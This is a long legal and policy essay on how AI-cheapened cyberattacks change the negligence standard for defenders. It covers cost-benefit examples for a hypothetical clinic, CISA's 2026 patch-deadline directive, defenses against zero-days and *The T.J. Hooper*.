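This worked example uses the same clinic and invented numbers. A breach would cost the clinic and its patients a total of $5 million. Patching within days, instead of on the next quarterly maintenance day, would cost $150,000 a year in staff, testing and service interruptions.

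When attacks are expensive, few attackers target the clinic, and its chance of a breach is 2 percent a year. Faster patching would cut that to 0.8 percent. That reduction is worth $60,000 a year, well below what faster patching costs, so the clinic may reasonably keep patching quarterly. When attacks become cheap, the chance of a breach rises to 10 percent. Attackers also exploit new flaws sooner, so more breaches happen after a patch is available but before the clinic installs it. Faster patching would now cut the chance to 3 percent, a reduction worth $350,000 a year, so a court should require it.

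| Conditions | Yearly cost of faster patching | Chance of a breach, without and with it | Yearly benefit | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive attacks | $150,000 | 2% and 0.8% | $60,000 | No |
| Cheap attacks | $150,000 | 10% and 3% | $350,000 | Yes |
| Cheap attacks, and AI tools for the defender | $90,000 | 10% and 3% | $350,000 | Yes |
| Cheap attacks, mostly before a patch exists | $90,000 | 10% and 9.5% | $25,000 | No |

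AI can also help the clinic, so the third row uses an assumed cost of $90,000 for faster patching. The evidence for such a saving is indirect. Several companies in Project Glasswing told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, but they were looking for flaws in their own code. The clinic needs tools that test and install other people's patches without breaking the log-in server. If such tools work, they tighten the standard even if nothing else changes. At $150,000, faster patching is worth requiring only if it lowers the chance of a breach by at least three percentage points, while at $90,000 a reduction of 1.8 points is enough.

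In the last row, attackers exploit most flaws before the maker has issued a patch. The clinic is in as much danger as before, but installing patches sooner prevents only one breach in twenty. The clinic would pay $90,000 for a benefit of $25,000.

The table shows why cheaper attacks don't make every precaution worth requiring. The benefit of a precaution that prevents breaches is the chance of a breach, times the share of breaches it would stop, times the loss. Cheap attacks raise the chance of a breach, so a precaution becomes more valuable if it still stops the same share. For some precautions, that share falls. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen to defenses that work by making an attack tedious, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. They expect defenses that put up a hard barrier to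 remain important.

A precaution that was once worth requiring can stop being worth its cost. Suppose the clinic spends $20,000 a year on a measure that tires out human intruders. When the chance of a breach was 2 percent and the measure stopped half of all breaches, it was worth $50,000 a year. If AI agents are responsible for most attacks and the measure stops only one breach in fifty, it is worth $10,000 a year, even though the chance of a breach has risen to 10 percent. A rule that still required it would divert money from better uses.

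### Spending on containment instead

When patches come too late, the clinic should consider containment, which means limiting the damage after an intruder gets in, for instance by keeping old records on a separate system or by detecting the intruder before all the files are gone. Containment lowers the loss from a breach but may not change the chance of one. Suppose it costs $150,000 a year and reduces the loss from $5 million to $3 million. If the annual chance of a breach is 10 percent, containment saves an expected $200,000 a year and is worth requiring. If the chance is 2 percent, it saves only $40,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

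The value of one precaution depends on which others the clinic already has. The next table adds the clinic's spending on precautions to its remaining expected loss, assuming attacks are cheap and patching costs $90,000.

| What the clinic adds | Total if most attacks come after a patch | Total if most attacks come before a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Faster patching | $240,000 | $565,000 |
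| Containment | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | $330,000 | $525,000 |

The clinic does best with faster patching alone if patches usually arrive in time, and with containment alone if they usually don't. Each measure can pass the test when judged by itself, but the test starts from the security the clinic actually had, so a plaintiff can't prove carelessness just by listing both and pointing to the one the clinic lacked. Once the clinic patches quickly, for example, containment would save only another $60,000 a year and would not be worth its $150,000 cost. A clinic that bought the wrong measure also can't defend itself by showing how much it spent.

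*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model. A defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws before an attack and on repairing them after one, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to fund one of these, both or neither. In the paper's simulations, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making it less likely. The model covers the defense of AI systems, not clinics' servers, so it supports the reasoning here only by analogy.

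### Nobody knows the probabilities

Lawyers will object that the 10 percent and the 3 percent are guesses. Sedona raises the same objection, imagining a cynic who says the court will use whatever probability gives the result it wants. Sedona replies that security professionals routinely estimate likelihoods and have published methods for doing so. That is true, but two professionals using the same method can disagree widely, as another of Sedona's invented cases shows.

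In that case, hackers steal the data of 2.5 million patients from a medical laboratory through a billing manager's computer. The computer was less secure than the others because the lab's largest client insisted on billing software that needed a weaker setup. Securing it would have meant losing that client and $1.8 million a year in profit. Both sides put the harm to patients at $10 million. The states' expert estimates that a secure computer would have lowered the yearly chance of a harmful breach by 28.2 percentage points, a benefit of $2.82 million. The lab's own risk assessment gives a reduction of 2.7 points, a benefit of $270,000. The lab was careless if the expert is right, because the benefit exceeds the lost profit, but reasonable if its own assessment is right.

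The Sedona Conference leaves the outcome to whichever expert the court believes. A court can simplify its task by first calculating the break-even point. The precaution cost $1.8 million and the harm was $10 million, so the precaution was worth taking if it lowered the chance of a breach by more than 18 percentage points. The court then has to decide only whether the reduction was larger than that, and it can ask what would have to be true for an unsecured computer to add that much risk. For the clinic's faster patching, the break-even point is three percentage points, or 1.8 with AI tools.

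Experts can also build an estimate from parts that are easier to debate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, then divides the result with AI by the result without it to measure the rise in attacks. If twice as many criminals are interested in clinics, and each makes two and a half times as many attempts, the number of attempts rises fivefold. If the success rate stayed the same, the clinic's chance of a breach would rise from 2 percent to nearly 10.

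The loss can be even harder to estimate than the probability. Sedona notes that published estimates of a breach's cost range from $0.58 to $200 or more per record. For the clinic's 30,000 records, that is a loss of $17,400 to $6 million or more. At the low end, no serious precaution would be worth its price. An expert who argues at length about the probability but takes the cost per record from a single industry report is spending effort in the wrong place.

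### Judging with hindsight

After a breach, it is easy to name the measure that would have stopped it, so Sedona's test uses the probability a careful person would have estimated at the time of the alleged failure, usually the date of the breach. The test also separates reasonableness from causation, since the lack of a measure may have caused the breach even if the measure was not worth its cost beforehand.

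Hindsight can also distort the cost of a precaution. When Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. But they had made a thousand runs, for just under $20,000, and they warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight" because nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. The clinic can make the same argument about its patches. A patient's lawyer will say that installing the one missing patch would have taken an afternoon. But if the clinic had no way of telling that patch from the hundreds of others, the relevant cost is the $150,000 for installing all of them quickly.

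That defense fails if something had singled out the patch. Suppose CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, and installing that one patch early would have cost the clinic $2,000 in overtime and lost appointments. Installing it would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $5 million loss by more than 0.04 percentage points. Many disputes over patching will therefore depend on how the parties describe the precaution. A court should choose the narrowest description that the defender could have acted on at the time.

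### Losses that fall on other people

A defender that weighs only its own losses will buy too little security. Suppose that $1.5 million of the $5 million loss would fall on the clinic and the rest on its patients. When attacks are cheap, faster patching saves the clinic $105,000 a year but costs $150,000, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will refuse it. Sedona's medical laboratory likewise counted $5 million in damage to itself and nothing for the patients in its risk assessment, which the drafters describe as common practice.

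This objection applies more to letting defenders decide for themselves than to the test, which counts everyone's losses. Liability is supposed to make the clinic count them too, but it does so only for losses the law recognizes. Sedona includes only harm for which a court in the relevant jurisdiction would give a remedy, and courts disagree about emotional distress and loss of privacy. Where a court excludes those, the test will require less security than patients would want.

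Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount* that when attackers choose the most rewarding targets, one organization's defenses may divert them to another. Organizations would then spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone. Bono offers this as an extension of a formal model and has not proved it. If Bono is right, the $350,000 benefit of the clinic's patching overstates the benefit to society, because some of the breaches it prevents would happen at other organizations instead.

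Displacement is probably less serious when attacks are very cheap. An attacker with time for only ten targets will replace one that drops out, but an attacker who can try every clinic would have tried the neighbor anyway. Attackers who still choose their victims may move on to others. One organization's security can also protect others, because intruders can use its systems to reach its customers or suppliers. Bono cites 2015 work by Gordon and colleagues showing that when breaches spread this way, society gains from more security than each organization would buy for itself.

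### Courts that seldom calculate

Hand put no numbers into the formula that made *Carroll Towing* famous. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), which Sedona's commentary discusses, he later acknowledged the "inherent uncertainties" of applying it to things that have no common measure, but still found it useful for showing which factor would decide a given case. It can do the same in hacking cases. In the medical laboratory's case, the formula shows that the outcome depends on how much risk one computer added, so the parties can stop arguing about the $1,000 price of securing it.

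Courts more often rely on custom. In one case that The Sedona Conference describes, a company sued its marketing-software provider over a breach and lost because it offered no evidence of what security was ordinary in the industry. Jurors may also resent a defendant that put a price on safety, and Sedona cites research on jurors and the Ford Pinto litigation. A clinic that keeps a memo comparing patching costs with expected losses therefore takes some risk, especially if the memo leaves out patients' losses.

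Data-security law itself gives the method some support. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court held that the Federal Trade Commission's statute calls for a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm to consumers. Sedona's proposal is also meant to combine calculation with custom. A plaintiff would need to show only that the defendant lacked a customary safeguard, unless the defendant could justify its absence, for instance by proving that the safeguard would have cost at least as much as it was worth. Proof that the defendant followed custom carries less weight, a principle that goes back to Hand's opinion in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper*.

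Industry custom is least reliable when the danger has changed quickly. If small clinics settled on quarterly patching when they faced a 2 percent chance of a breach, the habit is good evidence of what was sensible then but poor evidence of what is sensible at 10 percent. Industry practice may take years to catch up, and until it does, a court that relies on custom alone will apply a standard set for older, more expensive attacks. Even a rough comparison of a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent is better, provided the parties disclose where their numbers came from.

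## Setting deadlines for fixing known flaws

No organization can work through a cost-benefit formula for each of the hundreds of patches it receives in a year. A schedule of deadlines replaces most of that weighing with rules, set in advance, about which kinds of flaw justify an emergency repair and which can wait. The most detailed recent schedule is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued to federal agencies on June 10, 2026. It doesn't bind the clinic, but a lawyer, regulator or insurer who wants a specific deadline will probably start there.

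### Four questions and sixteen answers

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains the change partly by AI, which may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

- Exposure: can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Listing: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
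- Control: would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for each flaw in the public register, so an organization only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* explains that exposed machines come first because CISA has observed that attackers usually take over the inner parts of a network by misusing its ordinary tools, which patching does little to stop.

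The full set of deadlines is in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a software security center at Carnegie Mellon University. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs of an earlier break-in.

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
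| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and check |

Agencies therefore have three days to fix any flaw with at least three of the four risk factors. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* states this correctly, but some other summaries are misleading. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, gives three days for every listed flaw that lets an attacker take total control. An expert witness should work from the table, which allows 14 days for such a flaw if the machine is internal and nobody can automate the attack.

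The clinic's server faced the internet, and the flaw let thieves copy all the patient records. CERT/CC's definition of total control includes the disclosure of all information on a system. A federal agency in the clinic's position would have had at most 14 days to fix the flaw, or three days if CISA had listed it or attackers could automate the attack. Waiting from early March until April would have missed either deadline. If the flaw had been unlisted, hard to automate and had given attackers only partial control, the agency would have had 60 days, and a fix in April would have been in time.

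AI most directly affects the answer to the question about automation. If that answer changes from no to yes, the deadline gets shorter in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. For example, the deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed server drops from 14 days to three. Deadlines can therefore tighten as attackers' tools improve, without CISA rewriting the rule. FedRAMP is stricter. It tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, which seems the safer default after the Cairn attacks.

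### Checking for an earlier break-in

Installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in. If the clinic had installed its patch in April without checking for an intruder, it might have learned of the theft only when the records went on sale. For the most dangerous listed flaws, CISA therefore requires a "forensic triage", a quick check of whether someone has already compromised the machine.

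IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) complains that the directive is vague about what this involves, and expects it to mean searching logs for known traces of an attack. CISA's accompanying guidance is more specific. As Inside Privacy summarizes it, the recommended schedule starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog:

- Within 2 hours, decide whether the flaw needs a triage and which systems it might affect.
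- Within 24 hours, save the evidence that would disappear when a machine is switched off, install the patch, and begin isolating affected systems.
- Within 48 hours, look for stolen data, for accounts the intruder used and for ways back in that the intruder left behind.
- Within 72 hours, write a report and decide whether to escalate.

Collecting evidence comes before patching because installing a patch often means restarting the machine, which can erase traces of the intruder. A clinic with one IT employee couldn't keep to this schedule, especially over a weekend. IANS notes that the directive counts calendar days, so weekends count toward the deadline. The clinic could still copy the server's logs before patching and pay someone to read them the following week.

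### Sorting 10,000 flaws

CISA tested the approach on one large civilian agency. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* reports that only 1 percent of the agency's "vulnerability instances" (each is one flaw on one machine) had to be fixed within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next major upgrade.

An organization with 10,000 instances and the same proportions would have 100 to fix within three days, 3,900 due in 14 or 60 days, and 6,000 to leave for the next upgrade. If an emergency repair costs $500, a routine one $50, and a repair during a planned upgrade almost nothing extra, treating every instance as an emergency would cost $5 million. Following the table would cost $245,000, with $50,000 for emergencies and $195,000 for routine repairs. The costs are invented, but they show how a rule can set a very short deadline for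 a few flaws without requiring more work overall.

The 1 percent figure comes from a single agency. A web-hosting company, whose machines nearly all face the internet, would have more emergencies. The share will also grow if CISA lists more flaws or attackers learn to automate more attacks. If it rose to 5 percent and the organization could still defer 60 percent, the total in this example would be $425,000, less than a tenth of the cost of rushing everything.

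Urgent repairs also come in bursts. If an organization has a hundred a year, one flaw in a program that runs on 80 machines produces most of them in a single day. The organization should base its staffing on that day rather than on the average of two repairs a week.

### The rules CISA replaced

The directive replaces two earlier ones. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, the 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws on internet-facing systems. Tenable explains that the 2021 directive, which created the KEV catalog, allowed 14 days for recent flaws in the catalog and six months for older ones. That directive treated a listed flaw the same way on a public web server as on an internal printer.

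The new schedule is stricter for some flaws and looser for others. An old flaw in the catalog used to have a six-month deadline and now has 14 days at most. The deadline for a flaw outside the catalog on an exposed machine can go from 15 days to 60 if attacks on it are hard to automate and give the attacker only partial control. Many cataloged flaws on internal machines still have a 14-day deadline.

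SC Media reports that before the new table, CISA usually allowed two to three weeks to fix listed flaws but set three-day deadlines for several in products from the software company Ivanti. Agencies had to wait for CISA to announce a short deadline. Now they can use the table to work out the deadline themselves, including for flaws that CISA hasn't listed.

### How fast organizations patch in practice

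Most organizations take far longer than three days to fix a known flaw. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two CISA officials on Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual survey of breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the longest period the new table allows for a listed flaw.

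If organizations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, the 43-day figure probably covers only those, so typical performance was worse. But "fully fixed" is a strict measure, because a company that patched its public server in two days but missed a stored laptop would presumably count as unfinished.

A defendant that took 43 days to fix a flaw could offer these figures as evidence of custom, though that is a weak defense if the flaw was on an exposed server. The figures are more useful to a defendant accused of missing a three-day deadline that hardly anyone meets.

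Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often, and wrote that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. When reporters asked whether the deadline was realistic, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that CISA had discussed the time limits with several agencies and had rejected a 24-hour limit because three days was both fast and achievable. CISA also gave agencies 180 days to prepare, until December 7, 2026, and offered to help with the forensic work.

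Agencies' past record supports Beardsley. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75 percent of civilian agencies missed a deadline under a different directive, on the security settings of cloud services. The inspector general found that CISA has no power to compel them. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the 2021 directive had no penalty for late patching either. A court shouldn't treat a three-day deadline as normal government practice until there is evidence that agencies are meeting it.

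### What hurried patching can break

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

The update contained data for recognizing new kinds of attack, not a patch for a vulnerability, and CrowdStrike sent it automatically to everyone at once, so customers couldn't test it first. The case is better evidence against updating every machine at the same time than against updating quickly. With a three-day deadline, a large organization can install a patch on a few machines, watch them for a day and then patch the rest. The clinic has only one log-in server, so it can't work in stages, but it can back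 up the server and install the patch in the evening.

A clinic can weigh the risk that a patch causes an outage against the risk of waiting to install it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 percent chance of shutting down the clinic's server for a day, which would cost $30,000 in lost appointments. The expected cost is $600. Two weeks of testing would avoid that cost, but a break-in during those two weeks would cost $5 million. The delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.012 percentage points to the chance of a breach. For a flaw that criminals are already using against similar servers, the added risk is very likely higher. For most flaws on internal machines it is probably lower, which is a good reason to test those patches first.

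An organization can sometimes reduce the danger without installing the patch. Under the directive, if an unlisted flaw can be exploited automatically and gives an attacker total control, taking the machine off the internet extends the deadline from three days to 60. Once CISA has listed the flaw, agencies have three days even if they disconnect the machine. FedRAMP lets cloud providers delay a full repair if they have made the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically, but it expects them to fix listed flaws on CISA's schedule unless they have a valid technical reason not to.

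A rule for private organizations should allow the same choice. If the clinic had switched off remote access in the first week of March and patched in April, its doctors would have been unable to work from home for a few weeks, but criminals on the internet could not have reached the log-in program.

### How a federal rule reaches private firms

Cloud companies that sell to the government are the first affected. FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the date up to December 7, 2026. Companies that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, answered that such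 companies should not be selling to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). A provider that runs the same systems for all its customers will probably patch them faster for clinics too.

The directive doesn't apply directly to other contractors, but their contracts may come to include the deadlines because it directs agencies to review those contracts and decide what to change. An agency can also act against a contractor much sooner than a court could. Winter and Satter (2026), in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say*, report that the FBI removed an Accenture contractor on October 5, 2026, over a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of FBI employees. The bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor's failure to apply an available fix, according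 to DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*. CISA's new deadlines were not yet in force.

For everyone else, the directive matters mainly as evidence of how much care they owe. Tenable expects it to become a de facto standard, as the KEV catalog did, although Tenable sells products that help companies comply. In *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, Rosanes (2026) suggests that insurers may use it as a benchmark. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns companies that others may misread them as a schedule for all organizations.

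Failing to follow the table's ranking of flaws is better evidence against a private defender than missing the deadline. CISA set the three-day deadline after talking to federal agencies, which have far more staff than the clinic and can ask CISA for help. But CISA publishes most of the information needed to rank flaws for free, so sorting patches by risk costs even a small organization very little. A clinic might have a good excuse for taking ten days to patch its most exposed server, but it would be much harder to excuse putting that server in the same quarterly queue as its printers.

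Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that the directive joins similar guidance from India and the United Kingdom. Britain's guidance is aimed more directly at ordinary businesses. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, a government-backed certification open to small firms, has long required them to install critical and high-risk updates within 14 days. That single limit is easier for a small firm to follow than the sixteen combinations in CISA's table. It allows more time than the table for the most dangerous flaws, but less for many of the others.

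### How a deadline fails

A deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw comes too late for the first victims. The Record's *CISA shortens patch deadline for critical Ivanti, SolarWinds bugs* describes a critical flaw in help-desk software that researchers had found in September 2025. CISA cut the time for fixing it only after reports that attackers were using it. The new table partly solves this problem, because an automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine has a three-day deadline even if it is unlisted. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the php2shell flaws of October 2026 could let hackers take over a web server without a password, so they probably belonged in that group. An agency already using the table would not have needed to wait for CISA's listing on October 26, though no patching deadline helps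 against a zero-day, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

The schedule also fails if an organization doesn't know what machines it has. Nobody will patch a forgotten server within three days, and an attacker's AI agent may find it before the organization does. The directive therefore requires agencies to keep identifying and labeling the machines that outsiders can reach, and to update their lists of internet addresses every quarter. A quarterly list can be three months out of date, so the continuous search matters more. After a breach, a court should first ask when the organization last looked for exposed machines, and then how quickly it patched the ones it knew about.

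Attackers can also combine flaws that look harmless separately. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth* gives the example of one flaw in a web server on the edge of a network and another in the system that checks log-ins inside it. Neither is in the KEV catalog, and the table lets an agency put off fixing both. An intruder could use them together to get from the internet to control of the whole network. The objection is sound because the table scores each flaw alone, though Securin sells a competing way of ranking flaws.

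An organization can also meet its deadlines on paper and remain insecure. If it reports the share of all flaws fixed on time, it could miss all 100 urgent repairs in the earlier example and still score 99 percent. It could classify a server as internal because employees need a password, even though anyone on the internet can reach the log-in page. Or it could install a patch on the third day and never check whether someone had broken in. Wiley Rein advises firms that work with the government to review how they handle exceptions and record their decisions. Those records would help a court distinguish a careful defender from one that only met the deadline. Suppose one clinic closed off remote access on the first day, checked its logs, and patched on the sixth day. It took more care than a clinic that patched on the third day and did nothing else.

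## Requiring protection against flaws that have no patch

Suppose the criminal group had broken into the clinic in February, before a patch existed. A patient's lawyer would have to show that the clinic should have been ready for a flaw it didn't know about. That is reasonable to expect of a clinic, because any organization can foresee that its software has undiscovered flaws, even if it can't say where they are. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), signed in June by the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that new zero-days would emerge and that "breaches will occur". LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* describes a Google report on attackers who had used AI to find a new flaw, write a working exploit and prepare a large-scale attack.

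Protecting against unknown flaws mostly means making any single flaw less useful to an intruder. Zhang, the expert quoted in WashU's *Managing Mythos* (2026), points out that finding a weak spot is not the same as exploiting it, which existing defenses can make difficult. New York's financial regulator recommended many such defenses in two letters in May 2026. The letters create no new legal requirements, but Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026) tells companies to expect the letters to influence supervision and enforcement.

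### Seven defenses, in the order an intruder meets them

The clinic's doctors needed to log in from home, but the log-in page didn't have to be open to the whole internet. The clinic could have put it behind a gateway that admits only approved devices, and attackers would have had to get past the gateway before they could use the flaw. A gateway costs some money and leads to regular support calls, and gateways sometimes have zero-days of their own. A reviewer can scan the clinic's internet addresses from outside and compare the results with the clinic's list of machines that outsiders are supposed to reach.

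Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a hardware token, so an intruder can't get in with a stolen password alone. It may do nothing against a flaw that lets attackers skip the login step, but it can still stop them at the next system if that system also requires a second factor. Mushahwar and Overton, in *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*, cite an industry report in which identity weaknesses played a material role in nearly 90 percent of investigations. At an assumed $50 each, tokens for the clinic's sixty employees would cost $3,000, plus the time spent replacing lost ones. Login records show which accounts got in without a second factor. Reviewers should look most closely at these, which are often old, forgotten accounts.

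The clinic kept its log-in program and its records on one server, so whoever controlled the program could take the records. If the records had been on a separate machine that accepted only the requests doctors need, the intruder would have had to find another way to reach them. The clinic would have to buy the second machine and pay someone to write the rules, and the rules would occasionally block legitimate requests. A network diagram is weak evidence of separation because networks change after the diagram is drawn. A tester who starts from the log-in machine and tries to reach everything else would provide better evidence.

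Separation achieves little if the log-in program's account can read the whole database. A doctor might open 30 records in a day, so no account for ordinary visits needs permission to export 30,000. Strict limits annoy staff and could be dangerous in an emergency, so the clinic needs an override that records each use. A reviewer should ask for the list of accounts and permissions from the day of the breach and check it for former employees and suppliers. In the report that Mushahwar and Overton cite, attackers used outside suppliers' online applications in 23 percent of incidents.

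An alarm can detect what intruders do after they break in, such as copying thousands of files at night, even though nobody can write an alarm for an unknown exploit. The response may have to be automatic, because in the fastest case that the security company CrowdStrike recorded, criminals moved on from the first compromised machine in 27 seconds. A system that cuts off suspicious machines within seconds will sometimes cut off a doctor by mistake. A clinic would probably also have to pay an outside service to watch its network overnight. A reviewer can check the monitoring by comparing when past alerts went off with when somebody acted on them, or by staging a harmless intrusion and waiting for a response.

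Storing less data on connected systems limits the loss, whichever flaw attackers use. Suppose 18,000 of the clinic's 30,000 records belong to patients who haven't visited in years. The law may require the clinic to keep those records, but the clinic can move them to a disconnected disk. If the loss is proportional to the number of records, this reduces a $5 million loss to $2 million. The clinic has to sort the records once, and retrieving old ones takes longer. The same reasoning applies to files left on a transfer server, like those that criminals stole through the program MOVEit in 2023. A reviewer can count the records by date of last use and compare the result with the clinic's retention policy.

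Backups let a clinic resume work after an intruder encrypts or destroys its data, but they don't help patients whose records are already on sale. New York's regulator recommends testing whether backups are intact, whether anyone can alter them, and whether they can be restored in the planned time. This takes storage and perhaps a weekend of work each year. The best evidence is a dated report of a full restoration that includes how long it took.

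The Five Eyes agencies wrote that "it is not enough to have controls", and that leaders must be confident the controls will perform in a real incident. A court can apply the same idea to evidence, because a policy document proves only what the clinic intended, and it takes a test result to prove what worked. A proven gap in the controls still matters only if it caused the harm. If thieves only copied the records, for example, proving that the clinic never tested its backups doesn't help the patients' case.

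### Tugs without radios

A defender may answer that hardly anyone in its industry took the precaution. Hand (1932) gave the classic reply in *The T. J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and its pumps failed, in one case because loose coal had clogged the suction. Both crews got off safely, but the two barges sank.

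The owners of the coal sued the barges, and the barges' owner sued the tugs. The trial judge found all the vessels unseaworthy, the tugs because they had no working radio to receive the weather reports from Arlington. Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, reprints the part of Hand's appeal opinion on the radios. Four other tows had put into the breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the morning report, and the evening report was worse. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried radios, but these were the crews' private sets and were out of order. The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised them.

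The owner could fairly say that it had broken no custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Each tug owed only half the damages for its barge, because the barges had been unfit for a March gale.

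Hand found no settled custom on radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, and concluded that those without them were "too slack". The opinion is often quoted as if he had overruled a custom of sailing without radios. Later readers disagree about how broadly the case applies. Citing Hand (1932), a federal court in Ohio wrote in 1972 that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology shows it to be negligent. A 2001 commentary on health-data law cited the case for the broader idea that the availability of technology raises the standard of care.

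### When it becomes careless not to scan

An AI model that searches code for flaws resembles the radio in price, among other ways. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic's public model Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written in September 2026. At those rates, a scan that read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million would cost $300, which might be enough to go through a 200,000-line program ten times.

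The scanners also seem reliable enough to be useful. In a podcast from Mayer Brown (2026), a Cisco representative said that AI had cut a review of the company's 1.8 billion lines of code from an expected eight years to eight weeks, with about 3 percent false alarms. Outsiders, who know the code less well than Cisco knows its own, do worse. The maintainers of curl, for instance, rejected more than half of the published reports on their program. None of these figures measures how many flaws the models miss, so a clean scan does not prove that software is safe.

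The comparison is weakest on staffing. A tug's master only had to hear the forecast and turn into the breakwater, but a company that runs a scan needs someone to check the reported flaws and fix the real ones. Without that person, the scan gives it almost no protection. Suppose the $300 scan reports 40 flaws. A programmer spends half a day checking each one, finds that 30 are real, and spends a day fixing each of those. At $600 a day, the work costs $30,000, a hundred times the price of the scan. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* argues that security teams already have more warnings than they can handle and lack the capacity to fix things.

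The clinic bought its log-in program and probably never had the source code, so a duty to scan that code makes more sense for the software maker. The clinic can scan what it controls, such as its settings, its exposed machines and any forgotten keys, and it can ask its suppliers whether they scan their products. Wiley Rein's *Zero Day Factory* (2026) suggests that buyers consider requiring such testing in their contracts. It adds that wide availability of scanning tools may change the standard of care for both software developers and defenders.

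Other lawyers go further. Simon and colleagues expect plaintiffs to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what is "reasonable". Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) predicted in an earlier memorandum, *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity and Privacy*, that regulators may ask companies whether they had used such tools on their own software. In *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*, Ropes & Gray expects British organizations to be compared with "what was technically possible and commercially available at the time". Security Boulevard argues that if AI tools become standard, failing to use them may count as negligent, but using them recklessly may also count as unreasonable. Most of these predictions come from firms that sell advice on the subject, and none rests on a court decision about AI scanning.

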